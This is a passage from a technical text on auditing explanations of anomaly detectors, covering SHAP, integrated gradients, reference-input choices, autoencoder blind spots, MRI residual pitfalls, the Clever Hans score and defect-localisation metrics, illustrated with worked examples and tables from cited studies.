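They illustrate this with an imaginary prescription for a large amount of painkillers. The autoencoder reconstructs a much smaller amount. The patient's age of 30, the lack of illness and a prescription five days earlier all contribute to the gap, while a recent car accident offsets it. An investigator learns more from this than from a large residual on "drug amount" alone. For the tank, if SHAP compares the input with normal readings of $(3,3,3)$, it attributes a drop of 1 in the reconstruction of thermometer 1 to each of thermometers 2 and 3, which means thermometer 1 reads too high given the other two.

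To test the method, Antwarg and colleagues generated a million records with two sets of three features, where one feature in each set was the sum of the other two. They then replaced a sum with a random value in 5,000 records. For hand-built autoencoders that encoded these relations, the method identified the expected features in all but seven cases. It missed one feature in each of those seven, and all were corrected by using a larger background set (the sample of records from which SHAP takes its replacement values). However, the expected features were all three in the broken relation, although only the sum was wrong. The test therefore shows that the method can find a broken relation, which is easier than finding the faulty feature.

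The researchers also applied SHAP to the total error. They report that the top features were mostly the ones with the largest residuals, but give no figures. Agreement between SHAP and the residuals is only limited evidence that an explanation is right, because both can wrongly attribute the anomaly to the same healthy features.

### The reference input can reverse the answer

SHAP and integrated gradients both need a reference input. For the tank, any three equal readings $(t,t,t)$ are normal and have a score of zero, so each is a defensible choice. Integrated gradients from $(t,t,t)$ to $(3,0,0)$ gives the thermometers $6-2t$, $t$ and $t$:

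| Reference input | Thermometer 1 | Thermometer 2 | Thermometer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0,0) | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| (1,1,1) | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| (2,2,2) | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| (3,3,3) | 0 | 3 | 3 |

Every row adds up to the score of 6. The reference $(1,1,1)$ is the autoencoder's own reconstruction, and using it reproduces the residual heatmap. With the reference $(3,3,3)$, the jammed thermometer gets none of the score, because its reading is the only one that matches the reference.

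SHAP would give the same numbers. Idé and Abe (2023) prove in *Black-Box Anomaly Attribution* that SHAP agrees with integrated gradients, averaged over the same references, up to second-order terms, and the score in this example has no higher-order terms. Averaging over the training data doesn't remove the problem either. If the tank's usual temperature averages 2, all three thermometers get equal blame.

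*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) lists all zeros, the average of the data, samples from the training set, and a blurred copy of the input among the common choices of reference. For an image, all zeros means a black picture, which is often an anomaly itself. Integrated gradients divides the difference between the input's score and the reference's score among the pixels, so if the black picture scores 50 and the defective part scores 30, the heatmap must sum to $-20$. A better reference is a normal input that differs from the suspect one in as few features as possible, like $(0,0,0)$ for the tank. For a scratched lid, this would be a photograph of the same lid, in the same position and light, without the scratch. Such a photograph rarely exists, but one of a similar undamaged lid is closer to it than a black picture is.

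SHAP can fill in values that fit the features it leaves alone, or values drawn without regard to them. Sarpong and Commey note that the two approaches agree only when the features are independent. The choice matters for autoencoders because they usually catch anomalies when features that normally move together have stopped doing so. If SHAP ignores the relations between features, its replacements can be anomalous, like the smooth patch that covered the bent wire. Respecting those relations can be impossible. If thermometer 1 reads 3 and thermometer 2 reads 0, no value for thermometer 3 would be normal.

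### Do these methods explain the deviation at all?

Idé and Abe have a more basic objection. They study a model that predicts a measurement $y$ from other inputs, such as a building's energy use from the weather, and they want to explain the deviation $f(x)-y$. Since $y$ doesn't depend on $x$,

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial x_i}\bigl(f(x)-y\bigr) = \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

and integrated gradients gives the same attribution whatever the meter shows. A building that uses slightly more energy than predicted gets the same explanation as one that uses three times as much. Idé and Abe prove the same for SHAP and LIME, and call all three methods "deviation-agnostic".

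This proof doesn't carry over directly to an autoencoder's total error, because that score squares the difference. The slope of $(f(x)-y)^2$ is $2\,(f(x)-y)\,\partial f/\partial x_i$, which depends on the deviation. The objection applies better to the method of Antwarg and colleagues, where SHAP explains the reconstructed drug amount and the comparison with the prescribed amount only determines which features count as contributing or offsetting. Idé and Abe's other complaint, that the reference input is arbitrary, also applies to the total error, as the tank example shows.

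An alternative, likelihood compensation, searches near the observed input for the correction that would make the measurement most likely. The size of the correction to each feature is that feature's attribution. For example, an engineer might learn that the energy use would have looked normal if the outdoor temperature had been eight degrees lower. The method doesn't need a reference input or the training data.

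An auditor can apply a similar idea to an autoencoder by asking how far the score would fall if one feature took its best possible value. Setting thermometer 1 to 0 lowers the score from 6 to 0, while setting thermometer 2 or 3 to its best value, 1.5, lowers it only to 4.5. This singles out thermometer 1 as the jammed one. With only two thermometers, correcting either one lowers the score to 0, so the auditor can see that the fault can't be located.

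Searching for the best replacement values takes a lot of computation when inputs are large, and using a fixed replacement takes less. Antwarg and colleagues tried two fixed replacements, the feature's average over the dataset and the autoencoder's reconstruction. They tested both on 400 anomalies from each of two datasets, one of credit card payments and one of simulated network attacks. The table gives the average anomaly score.

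| Features replaced | Cards, with averages | Cards, with reconstructions | Attacks, with averages | Attacks, with reconstructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0252 | 0.0252 | 0.0005 | 0.0005 |
| Largest residual only | 0.0197 | 0.0197 | 0.0011 | 0.0005 |
| Set chosen with SHAP | 0.0173 | 0.0173 | 0.0006 | 0.0003 |
| Set chosen with LIME | 0.0189 | 0.0187 | 0.0023 | 0.0004 |
| Random set | 0.0181 | 0.0182 | 0.0017 | 0.0004 |

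On the network data, replacing features with their averages raised the score whichever features were replaced, probably because the averages were themselves anomalous. The SHAP set did best throughout, by a statistically significant margin, but on the card data a random set achieved most of the same reduction and beat LIME. A falling score is therefore weak evidence that an explanation chose the right features unless it is compared with the result for a random set.

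### Six heatmaps for the sound of a wood planer

Heatmaps also work on sound once software has turned the recording into a spectrogram, a picture with time along one axis and pitch along the other. In *Toward Faithful Explanations in Acoustic Anomaly Detection*, Elrashid, Deschênes and colleagues (2026) used ten-second recordings from an industrial planer. They trained on 4,327 normal recordings and tested on 3,235 more, 105 of which captured a broken, stuck or unevenly thick board.

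They compared an ordinary autoencoder with a masked one. During training, the masked version received spectrograms with 30% of the small patches blanked out, and the loss counted only its errors on those patches. The network therefore had to infer each missing patch from its surroundings instead of copying it. In use, it received the whole spectrogram, like the ordinary version.

The masked autoencoder was slightly worse at detecting anomalies. Its average AUC over five training runs was 0.864, compared with 0.885 for the ordinary one, a gap smaller than the variation between runs. It was also sensitive to its settings, and its AUC fell as low as 0.569 with other patch sizes and amounts of masking.

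The researchers then made six kinds of heatmap for each autoencoder. One was the residual, and the other five used the slope of the total error: a plain saliency map, SmoothGrad (which averages the slope over noisy copies of the input), integrated gradients, GradSHAP (which uses random references), and Grad-CAM (which works on a late layer of the encoder and gives a coarse map). To judge the heatmaps, they marked the audible anomalies in 46 recordings to the nearest second, leaving out recordings where the fault was unclear. They then summed each heatmap over all pitches, kept the highest peaks, and checked whether these fell in the marked seconds.

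The masked autoencoder did better than the ordinary one with all six methods. Its best F-score was 0.63, using the saliency map, while the ordinary autoencoder's best was 0.55, using the residual. This is encouraging but not conclusive, because 34 of the 46 recordings had the same type of fault, and the best scores come from trying ten cut-offs for the peaks on those same recordings.

For faithfulness, Elrashid and colleagues replaced the highlighted parts of the input $x$ with the autoencoder's reconstruction of them, giving a new input $x'$, and calculated

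$$\text{faithfulness} = \max\!\left(1 - \frac{o(x')}{o(x)},\; 0\right)$$

The masked autoencoder also performed best here. Its residual heatmap did best when it highlighted only the top few per cent of the recording, while Grad-CAM was the worst method overall.

The tank example shows how to read such a score. Replacing thermometer 1 with its reconstruction gives $(1,0,0)$ and a faithfulness of 0.89, while replacing thermometer 2 gives 0.22. But with only two thermometers, replacing either gives 0.75, so a heatmap that highlights the working thermometer scores the same as one that highlights the broken one. Like the test of WAND, this test favours one kind of explanation, the residual heatmap, because it highlights the places where substituting the reconstruction changes the input most. Each autoencoder also supplied its own replacements, so the two weren't tested in quite the same way.

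Masking may well reduce copying, but it doesn't by itself stop blame from spreading to working sensors. If an autoencoder predicts each thermometer's reading as the average of the other two, it reconstructs the input $(3,0,0)$ as $(0,\,1.5,\,1.5)$. The squared residuals are 9, 2.25 and 2.25, so the two working thermometers still account for a third of the total.

### Anomalies that leave no residual

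All these methods divide up a score, so they have almost nothing to divide when an anomaly scores near zero. *Where Does Detection Fail?* (2026), which studies detectors for industrial control systems, separates failures of the model that produces the residual from failures of the rules that turn residuals into alarms. An auditor who finds a missed anomaly should make the same distinction, because the anomaly may have left no residual or one masked by larger errors elsewhere.

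Bouman and Heskes (2025), in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable*, prove that purely linear autoencoders will always reconstruct some anomalies with no residual. Such a network reproduces every point on a flat surface that passes through the normal data and extends indefinitely. If the tank is normally between 0 and 10 degrees, readings of $(300,300,300)$ should set off an alarm, but the autoencoder copies them perfectly and gives them a score of zero, so every attribution in this section would be blank.

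Real autoencoders are nonlinear, but many use ReLU units, which output zero below a threshold and rise in a straight line above it. Far from the training data, these units stop switching on and off, so the network behaves like a linear one. Sigmoid units level off instead and extrapolate less, although Bouman and Heskes found that autoencoders with sigmoid units can still reconstruct points between two clusters of normal data too well.

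They showed both problems on handwritten digits, with an autoencoder that compressed each image to two numbers. They decoded a grid of these two-number codes into images, then fed each image back in to measure its reconstruction error. After training on the digits 4, 5 and 7, they found an image that resembled none of these but had an error of 0.014, while the best-reconstructed training image had an error of 8.47. After training on 0 and 1, a blend of the two digits had an error of 0.022, while the lowest error for a training image was 1.61.

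Whether such images appeared depended on the digits and the random starting values. Sometimes a region of low error vanished after one round of training and returned after the next. An audit of one trained network is therefore weak evidence about another, even one with the same design and data.

Bouman and Heskes recommend searching for these inputs before relying on an autoencoder. The grid works for two-number codes, and for longer codes they suggest using optimisation to look for low-error images directly. Someone then has to check the results, because some are harmless. One low-error region, for example, contained slanted 1s that were merely uncommon. A successful search proves that the detector has a blind spot, but not that real defects will fall into it. Blind spots can also make the replacement method unreliable, because a correction may lower the score by moving the input into one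 of them instead of making it normal.

### Residuals that follow brightness

The best-documented case of misleading residuals comes from brain scans. In FLAIR scans, a common type of MRI, many tumours and lesions look bright. In *Challenging Current Semi-Supervised Anomaly Segmentation Methods for Brain MRI*, Meissen, Kaissis and Rueckert (2021) evened out the contrast of each scan and marked everything above a certain brightness, without any learning. They measured the result by the Dice coefficient, which is the F1 score applied to the individual points of a scan.

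On one set of multiple sclerosis scans, brightness scored 0.374 and the best learned detector scored 0.333. On another, the scores were 0.431 and 0.342. A more elaborate detector narrowly beat brightness on tumours, 0.759 to 0.738, but did worse than brightness on two sets of lesions. Most of the learned detectors used residuals, and the researchers concluded that calculating the residual made the map worse than the original scan.

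Meissen, Wiestler and colleagues (2022) explain why in a follow-up study, *On the Pitfalls of Using the Residual Error as Anomaly Score*. They pasted discs of uniform brightness into healthy scans, then simulated an autoencoder that removed the disc perfectly but blurred the rest of the picture. Even slight blurring made discs hard to find if their brightness was between 0.2 and 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, where the brain averaged about 0.45. Blurring causes errors along every sharp edge, and these errors are larger than the difference between a disc of ordinary brightness and the tissue it covers.

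Texture made almost no difference to detection. When the researchers shuffled the pixels inside the disc, it was about as hard to find as a uniform disc of average brightness, although a person would see the scrambled patch at once. Trained autoencoders had the same weakness. More accurate ones didn't solve it, because the networks with the lowest reconstruction error also tended to copy the disc, which made it harder to detect.

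Drawing on both studies, an auditor can compare the residual heatmap with a plain brightness map, since a detector that does no better than the brightness map has probably not learned much about anatomy. The auditor can also paste in patches of different brightness, including the average, and see which ones raise the score. The researchers suspect that colour photographs suffer less from this problem, so these checks matter most for greyscale images such as X-rays and MRI scans.

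Newer detectors pass the brightness comparison more convincingly. Kafee Hernashki and Chatterjee (2026), in *MIRTO*, tested three residual-based detectors on T2 scans, another type of MRI, from 312 people with brain tumours. At an equal volume of false alarms, all three beat T2 brightness by 0.28 to 0.46 in Dice. But brightness in FLAIR scans, which the detectors did not use, ranked the points within each person's brain slightly better on average than the detectors did, though it never scored higher on Dice.

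At their working threshold, the three detectors found over 90% of the large lesions but at most 12 of the 165 small ones. Most of the missed lesions scored above the median for the same person's healthy tissue. That is a weak test, but it suggests that the residual was often present and the threshold removed it, so an auditor should look at the heatmap before a cut-off is applied. The auditor should also check that the heatmap lines up with the scan. When Kafee Hernashki and Chatterjee read one detector's stored maps with the axes in the wrong order, its AUC over individual points fell from 0.873 to 0.583, so the detector could easily have seemed to highlight the wrong places.

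Scans of healthy people can also have large residuals. Frotscher, Baumgartner and Wolfers (2025), in *Deep Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Brain Imaging*, trained six detectors on almost 3,000 healthy scans of people aged 6 to 89. On separate healthy volunteers, all six raised more false alarms for older people and for men. More training data brought only modest gains. An auditor therefore needs to compare residuals across groups of normal inputs, because a heatmap of a single older patient can't show whether the highlighted region is diseased or reflects normal aging.

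Part of the trouble is the score's formula. *ARES* (2022) points out that summing squared residuals assumes every feature's error follows the same bell curve. But errors along the edges of the brain vary far more than errors in smooth tissue. One remedy is to divide each residual by the normal variation at that point. A residual of 0.3 where healthy values typically vary by 0.3 then counts for 1, while a residual of 0.2 where they vary by 0.05 counts for 4.

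*Leveraging healthy population variability in deep learning unsupervised anomaly detection* (2023) used the variation among healthy people to adjust the error map, and tested this on brain PET scans with simulated disease. The correlation between the map and the true location of the disease rose from 0.441 to 0.487, a small gain given how much the results varied between scans. But the adjusted map no longer adds up to the original score. If the detector still raises alarms based on plain squared residuals, the adjusted map may point a doctor to the right place, but it can hide the edge errors that set off the alarm.

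## Comparing explanations with annotated defects

The most direct way to judge a heatmap is to compare it with a defect mask. Kauffmann and colleagues (2020) did this for one detector from each family and summarized the result as a single number, the Clever Hans score. The score revealed some striking mismatches, but it has flaws and can rank a better detector below a worse one.

### Three detectors on the same pictures

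The researchers used two datasets. MVTec AD contains images of real product defects, with masks marking the defects. MNIST-C contains small handwritten digits with fifteen kinds of artificial corruption, such as blur, fog and added lines. Because software produced the corruptions, comparing a digit before and after shows exactly which pixels changed.

They trained a KDE model, an autoencoder and a deep one-class model for each collection. For KDE, they chose the $\gamma$ that maximised the likelihood of held-out normal pictures. The autoencoder compressed each digit to 64 numbers and each product photograph to 512. The deep model used features from a network trained to recognise letters (for the digits) or classify ordinary photographs (for the products). A final linear layer put these features on a common scale, and they tuned that layer on a validation set that included some anomalies.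 They tuned the other two models on normal pictures only, so the deep model had an advantage in detection.

It had the highest AUC in 13 of the 15 MVTec AD categories. On the digits, the autoencoder came first or joint first for 12 of the 15 corruptions.

Next, they traced each score back to the pixels with the backward rules described earlier and removed negative values from the heatmaps. They measured the match between heatmap and mask by cosine similarity:

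$$\cos(R,m)=\frac{\sum_i R_i\,m_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i R_i^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_i m_i^2}}$$

Here $R_i$ is the relevance of pixel $i$, and $m_i$ is 1 inside the mask and 0 outside. The result is 1 if the heatmap has exactly the shape of the mask and 0 if the two don't overlap. Kauffmann and colleagues call it the explanation accuracy and subtract it from the detection accuracy, both on a scale of 0 to 100:

$$\text{Clever Hans score} = \text{AUC} - \text{explanation accuracy}$$

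A high score means that the detector ranks the pictures well while its heatmaps miss the defects. These are the categories with the highest score for each detector on MVTec AD:

| Detector and category | AUC | Clever Hans score | Explanation accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| KDE, wood | 94.7 | 62.6 | 32.1 |
| Autoencoder, bottle | 95.0 | 69.1 | 25.9 |
| Deep one-class, toothbrush | 96.4 | 76.0 | 20.4 |

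The last column follows from the other two, since 94.7 − 62.6 = 32.1. If a heatmap covers the whole defect and some harmless surface with equal intensity, its cosine similarity is the square root of the defect's share of the highlighted area. A value of 0.321 therefore corresponds to such a heatmap with a defect share of about 10%. The corresponding share is 7% for the bottle and 4% for the toothbrush.

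The toothbrush AUC is also rather uncertain because the test set contains only 12 defect-free toothbrushes (Bergmann, Batzner and colleagues, 2021, *The MVTec Anomaly Detection Dataset*). Each one is involved in a twelfth of the comparisons used to calculate the AUC, so one unusual toothbrush could move it by 8 points.

### What the heatmaps showed

On a plank with small holes, the KDE heatmap highlighted the stripes of the grain, which completely obscured the holes. On a digit crossed by a dotted line, KDE marked the dots correctly but also marked the whole area of the digit.

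The bottle, photographed from above, had a large patch of contamination in the middle, but the autoencoder's heatmap marked fine details around the outside. One of the digit corruptions leaves only the digit's outline and turns its interior from white to black. The autoencoder's heatmap marked the outline but not the interior, where the change was most obvious.

The deep model's heatmap for an open zipper mostly followed the border between the fabric and the white background, not the opening. For a digit with white stripes added along the sides, the heatmap marked the edges of the stripes and hardly anything inside them.

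Each of these pictures comes from one of the three categories where its detector scores highest. They show how badly a heatmap can miss, but not how often.

### Why each detector goes wrong

The case for a structural fault is strongest for KDE, because Kauffmann and colleagues can derive its averaging from the formula.

As before, $d_j$ is the squared distance to normal example $j$, and $\bar d$ is the average of these distances over all $N$ examples. Taking $\bar d$ out of the soft minimum leaves the score unchanged:

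$$o(x) = \bar d-\frac{1}{\gamma}\log\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp\bigl(-\gamma\,(d_j-\bar d)\bigr)$$

If every $\gamma\,(d_j-\bar d)$ is close to zero, the approximation $e^t\approx 1+t$ applies to each term, and the sum becomes

$$\sum_{j=1}^{N}\bigl(1-\gamma\,(d_j-\bar d)\bigr)=N$$

because deviations from an average add up to zero. The score is then $\bar d$ minus a constant, $\log(N)/\gamma$. The average distance itself splits into two parts:

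$$\bar d=\lVert x-\bar x\rVert^2+\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\lVert x_j-\bar x\rVert^2$$

Only the first part, the squared distance from the input to the mean $\bar x$ of the normal examples, depends on the input. The second part measures how widely the normal examples spread around that mean.

For example, suppose the normal examples are the numbers 0 and 10. With $\gamma=1$, an input of 5 scores 24.3 and an input of 0 scores 0, which is the right order because 0 is a normal example and 5 is not. With $\gamma=0.001$, the input of 5 scores about 24 points *less* than the input of 0, because 5 is the mean of the normal examples. Similarly, a detector with such a small $\gamma$ would give its lowest score to a blurry blend of all the sound planks, which doesn't look like any real plank.

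The results on digits fit this account. KDE had an AUC of 8.0 on one kind of blur and 8.1 on another, so it gave blurred digits a lower score than sharp ones in about 92% of pairs. Blurring a digit probably brings it closer to the average digit. But blur could also bring a digit closer to its individual neighbours, so these results don't prove the account.

Having many dimensions doesn't guarantee the averaging, however. It makes the distances similar relative to their size, but the approximation holds only if their differences are small compared with $1/\gamma$. An auditor can test for averaging by checking whether the softmin weights from the backward pass are all close to $1/N$. If a few examples have most of the weight, the derivation doesn't apply and a misplaced heatmap needs another explanation.

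Later work by the same group suggests that this setting matters. Kauffmann and colleagues (2024) tested D2Neighbors, a close relative of KDE that also compares raw pixels. They chose $\gamma$ so that the effective number of neighbours was, on average, a quarter of the training set. Its heatmaps mostly highlighted the real defects, although a noticeable part of the relevance still fell on the background. The two studies used separately prepared photographs and show different examples, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but it suggests that comparing pixels doesn't by itself produce a heatmap as bad as the one for the plank.

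Kauffmann and colleagues attribute the autoencoder's fault to its poor reconstructions, saying that the contamination in the bottle was easier to reproduce than the harmless details around it. This is plausible but doesn't explain why the contamination was easy to reproduce. Bouman and Heskes review several possible reasons from other research. The network may have learned to copy whatever it receives, which a sufficiently short code should prevent. The anomaly may share simple features, such as edges and patches of colour, with normal pictures. Or it may happen to be among the inputs that the network reproduces exactly. Each of these could produce the same heatmap. An auditor can at least check whether the contamination appears in the reconstruction. If it does, the detector's reference is abnormal and the residual heatmap is unreliable for that picture.

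Kauffmann and colleagues argue that the deep model discards variations that matter, citing the striped digit, where the heatmap is blank at the outer border even though the stripes reach it. This is the least certain of the three accounts because relevance passes back through many layers in this model, and the backward rules themselves could have caused some of the blank area.

A direct test of the structural explanation would keep the detector the same and enlarge its training set. The 2020 study instead kept the training set the same and changed the detector. This shows that structure matters, but for the autoencoder and the deep model it doesn't show that more data would fail to help. (Since the detectors fail in different ways, the researchers also tried combining them.)

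### A fault that came from the data

The watermarks on horse photographs that misled the Fisher vector classifier can also mislead an anomaly detector. Liznerski and colleagues showed this with FCDD, whose output is already a coarse heatmap. They reversed the usual setup, training it with horse photographs from PASCAL VOC as the anomalies and ImageNet photographs as the normal examples. A sound detector would highlight the horses.

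In some photographs, the heatmap instead highlighted the watermark in the lower left corner and gave low values to the rest. In others it highlighted bars, grids and fences, because many of the photographs show horses jumping over bars or standing in enclosures. FCDD's score is the sum of its grid entries, so these regions raised the score.

This comes from the training data, not the detector's structure. Training rewarded the network for giving horse photographs a high score, and watermarks and fences were more common in those photographs than in the normal ones. Nothing in the training indicated which of these differences mattered. Unlike with KDE, the remedy is therefore to change the data. Liznerski and colleagues suggest cleaning or extending it, for example with horses in open fields or fences without horses.

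The experiment is evidence about the many detectors that train with stand-ins for anomalies, but not about those trained only on normal pictures. For example, if an engineer always pastes artificial defects with sharp outlines onto pictures of sound products, the detector may learn to detect sharp outlines.

### What the Clever Hans score gets wrong

Imagine a picture with a four-pixel defect and a heatmap that highlights just one of those pixels. All the relevance lies on the defect, so the detector is responding to the right thing. But the cosine similarity is only

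$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1}\,\sqrt{4}}=0.5$$

and a detector with a perfect AUC gets a Clever Hans score of 50. A scratch can be obvious from one end alone, so a detector has no need to respond to every pixel of it. Now imagine a heatmap that highlights all four pixels and twelve harmless ones equally. Its cosine similarity is also 0.5, even though three quarters of the relevance lies outside the defect. The measure can't distinguish a heatmap that is too narrow from one that is mostly wrong.

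Cosine similarity also lacks a fixed baseline. A heatmap with the same value everywhere gives no information about where the defect is, yet its cosine similarity is the square root of the defect's share of the picture. That is 0.1 for a defect covering 1% of the picture, 0.2 for 4% and 0.5 for 25%. The toothbrush result of 20.4, or 0.204 on this scale, would be no better than a uniform heatmap's score if the defects covered about 4% of the picture, and about twice that score if they covered 1%. Explanation accuracies for categories with different defect sizes therefore can't be compared directly.

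The subtraction causes further trouble, because anything that lowers the AUC also lowers the Clever Hans score. If the detector in the four-pixel example got worse and its AUC fell to 75, its score would improve from 50 to 25. The study's own results contain a clear case of this:

| Detector on zippers | AUC | Explanation accuracy | Clever Hans score |
|---|---|---|---|
| KDE | 61.4 | 7.7 | 53.7 |
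| Deep one-class | 92.4 | 17.5 | 74.9 |

The deep model finds more of the defective zippers and its heatmaps match the masks better, but its Clever Hans score is 21 points worse.

KDE has its highest Clever Hans score on MVTec AD for wood, but its heatmaps are much worse for the categories with the next two highest scores, grid and zipper, with explanation accuracies of 10.3 and 7.7, compared with 32.1 for wood. Among the digit corruptions, KDE has its third-highest score on spatter, but its AUC there was 44.5, which is worse than guessing, so the detector wasn't right for the wrong reasons.

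This weakens one argument for a structural cause, which is that the worst-affected categories differ between detectors. The third-highest score for the autoencoder on MVTec AD was 64.8, and its AUC was lower than that in nine of the fifteen categories, so those nine could not have made the list however bad their heatmaps were. The lists also partly overlap, with wood and grid appearing for both KDE and the autoencoder, and zipper for both KDE and the deep model. Comparing the heatmaps that different detectors produce for the same picture is better evidence, because it does not depend on AUC.

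### Other ways to measure agreement

Researchers who study how well detectors locate defects have developed several alternatives. The table shows some of them applied to the four-pixel defect in a 10-by-10-pixel picture.

| Heatmap | Cosine similarity | Pixel AUC | Intersection over union | Relevance inside the mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One defect pixel | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.25 | 100% |
| All four defect pixels and 12 others | 0.50 | 0.94 | 0.25 | 25% |
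| Every pixel equally | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.04 | 4% |

Pixel AUC is AUC applied to pixels instead of images. Liznerski and colleagues calculate it for each image and average the results. Its advantage is a fixed baseline of 0.5. But in this example, it gives a much higher score to the heatmap with most of its relevance in the wrong place, because the 84 harmless pixels that stay dark outweigh the 12 that light up.

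Pixel AUC can be misleadingly high, especially when defects are small. Bergmann and colleagues report that only 2.7% of the pixels in the MVTec AD test set are anomalous. Suppose a 10,000-pixel photograph contains a 100-pixel defect, and a heatmap gives 400 harmless pixels higher values than the entire defect and all other harmless pixels lower values. Its pixel AUC is still 0.96, even though an inspector who followed it would look in the wrong place first.

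This happens with real detectors. *Towards Accurate Unified Anomaly Segmentation* (2025) shows a map from the detector UniAD that has a high pixel AUC despite obvious false alarms. *From Benchmark Performance to Tool Deployment* (2026) describes a PatchCore model with a pixel AUC of 0.989. For one metal nut, the model's predicted region and the mask had an intersection over union of 0.673, meaning that the area they shared was 67.3% of the area they covered together.

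One alternative is average precision, which approximates the area under the precision–recall curve. It is high only if the brightest pixels are mostly defect pixels. For the heatmap with 400 misplaced pixels, it is 0.11. In results collected by Liznerski and colleagues, an early autoencoder had a mean pixel AUC of 0.82 on MVTec AD. Bergmann and colleagues found that an updated version had a mean area under the precision–recall curve of 0.241. Part of the drop reflects a lower baseline, since a random map would score about 0.03 on this measure instead of 0.5.

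Intersection over union and the Dice coefficient require a threshold that turns the heatmap into a region. They always rank two regions in the same order (an intersection over union of 0.673 is equivalent to a Dice coefficient of 0.80), so the choice between them matters less than the choice of threshold. *Towards Accurate Unified Anomaly Segmentation* uses the threshold that gives the best combination of precision and recall for each category. This is fair for comparing detectors, but it requires defect masks, which a factory that has not yet had a defect does not have.

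All measures that pool pixels across defects favour large defects. If a photograph has one defect of 900 pixels and another of 100, a map that marks only the larger one covers 90% of the defective pixels. Per-region overlap (PRO) averages the share covered in each defect, which gives 50%. Researchers usually plot PRO against the false positive rate, the share of defect-free pixels that the map marks as defective, and report the area under the curve up to a false positive rate of 30%, called AUPRO. *A Structured Benchmark for Text-Guided Anomaly Detection* (2026) uses AUPRO as its main measure of localisation because pooled measures favour large defects.

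Whether it is strict enough is in dispute. Bertoldo, Ameln and colleagues (2024), in *AUPIMO*, show two photographs from the pill category of MVTec AD and the maps from the best detector for that category. The detector has a pixel AUC of 98.7% and an AUPRO of 96.7%, yet its map has higher values for the sound pill than for the defective one. The limit on false positives is largely responsible, as figures from Bergmann and colleagues show for the best and the worst of seven methods:

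| Limit on the false positive rate | Best method | Worst method at the 30% limit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.974 | 0.784 |
| 30% | 0.924 | 0.528 |
| 5% | 0.734 | 0.249 |
| 1% | 0.432 | 0.113 |

With no limit, even the worst method gets a respectable score. Bertoldo and colleagues propose a much stricter measure, AUPIMO. It uses only thresholds at which the detector marks, on average, between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000 pixels of the *normal* pictures, or 10 to 100 pixels in a photograph of 1,000 by 1,000. For each defective picture, AUPIMO gives the average share of the defect that the detector finds at those thresholds. Setting the range with normal pictures avoids adjusting the measure to the defects that happen to be in the test set. Because each defective picture has its own result, an auditor can see whether a middling average comes from many middling maps or from a mixture of good and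 useless ones.

These measures come from research on locating defects, but an auditor needs to know whether the defect produced the score. A detector such as PatchCore can produce a map that outlines a defect well while its score comes from a single patch elsewhere. The auditor therefore has to apply the measure to an attribution of the score, not to the map the detector displays. The most direct measure is then the one in the last column of the table with the four-pixel defect, which gives the share of positive relevance that falls inside the mask. It doesn't penalise a heatmap for covering only part of a defect, so an auditor who also wants to know whether the heatmap covers the whole defect needs a second measure, such as PRO.

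No measure can be more precise than the masks it relies on. Bergmann and colleagues, who drew the masks for MVTec AD, preferred to mark ambiguous pixels and those at the border of a defect as anomalous. For a bent part, they marked both where it was and where it should have been, and for a missing part, they marked the empty place. A heatmap that covers only the bent part therefore scores lower on most measures even though it is right. Other anomalies have no definite location, so a mask can't show where they are.

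### Reporting the two results separately

The Clever Hans score is the difference between detection AUC and explanation accuracy, so it hides the two separate values, which an auditor needs most. A detector with an AUC of 95 and an explanation accuracy of 35 gets the same score as one with an AUC of 65 and an explanation accuracy of 5, but the first may need a better test set or a closer look at its heatmaps, while the second doesn't work. An audit should report both values for each category, together with the explanation accuracy that a uniform heatmap would get on the same masks.

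Even then, averages can hide pictures that the detector gets right for the wrong reason. AUC describes the whole test set, so the auditor needs to set a detection threshold to sort the defective pictures one by one. Suppose a detector raises an alarm for 54 of 60 defective planks, and in 20 of those 54 at least half the relevance lies inside the mask. The report would then list 20 planks detected mainly because of the defect, 34 detected mainly because of something else, and 6 missed. The cut-off of one half is arbitrary, so the auditor should set it before looking at the heatmaps and check whether a slightly different one changes the results. The auditor should then examine the 34 planks, whose heatmaps may point to a wrong feature but may also reflect a carelessly drawn mask or a faulty explanation.

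## Finding wrong features when no defects are annotated

Most people who run an anomaly detector have no defect masks, so they can't calculate how much of the relevance falls on the defect. An auditor can still find out what kind of feature the detector responds to, and whether irrelevant changes to the images affect its scores.

Kauffmann and colleagues (2024) did both with D2Neighbors, a method related to KDE that compares raw pixels. The figures below come from their preprint; *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the study in 2025.

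### A good test score to begin with

The researchers shrank the MVTec AD photographs to 224 by 224 pixels and kept the five categories in which D2Neighbors had an F1 score of about 0.9 or more: bottle, capsule, pill, toothbrush and wood. Its average F1 was 0.92, and it missed 4% of the defects.

That F1 score is less impressive than it looks, because most of the test photographs show defects. Bergmann and colleagues list 23 sound and 109 defective capsules, so a program that flagged every capsule would have a recall of 1, a precision of 0.83 and an F1 of 0.90. On the 26 sound and 141 defective pills, its F1 would be 0.92. D2Neighbors did about as well as this program, with 0.91 on capsules and 0.92 on pills. It had a clearer advantage on toothbrushes (0.93 against 0.83) and wood (0.93 against 0.86).

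### Rewriting the input as frequencies

The pixel heatmaps for D2Neighbors assigned some relevance to the background but couldn't show what the detector was responding to there. The detector might have been responding to a change of lighting, which shifts a whole area gradually, or to grainy noise, which makes neighbouring pixels differ.

Frequency distinguishes these two cases. In a picture, a low frequency is a gradual change in brightness, and a high frequency is a rapid alternation from one pixel to the next. The discrete cosine transform (DCT) rewrites a picture as a sum of as many wave patterns as it has pixels, ranging from uniform grey to a fine checkerboard. The inverse transform restores the picture exactly.

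Vielhaben, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2023), in *Explainable AI for Time Series via Virtual Inspection Layers*, use this property to explain a model in terms it never trained on. They put two extra steps in front of the model, a transform $T$ and its inverse:

$$f(x) = f\bigl(T^{-1}(T(x))\bigr)$$

The model still receives $x$, so its output stays the same and it needs no retraining. But the frequencies $T(x)$ are now a layer of the network, so a backward pass can reach them. The researchers call this a virtual inspection layer.

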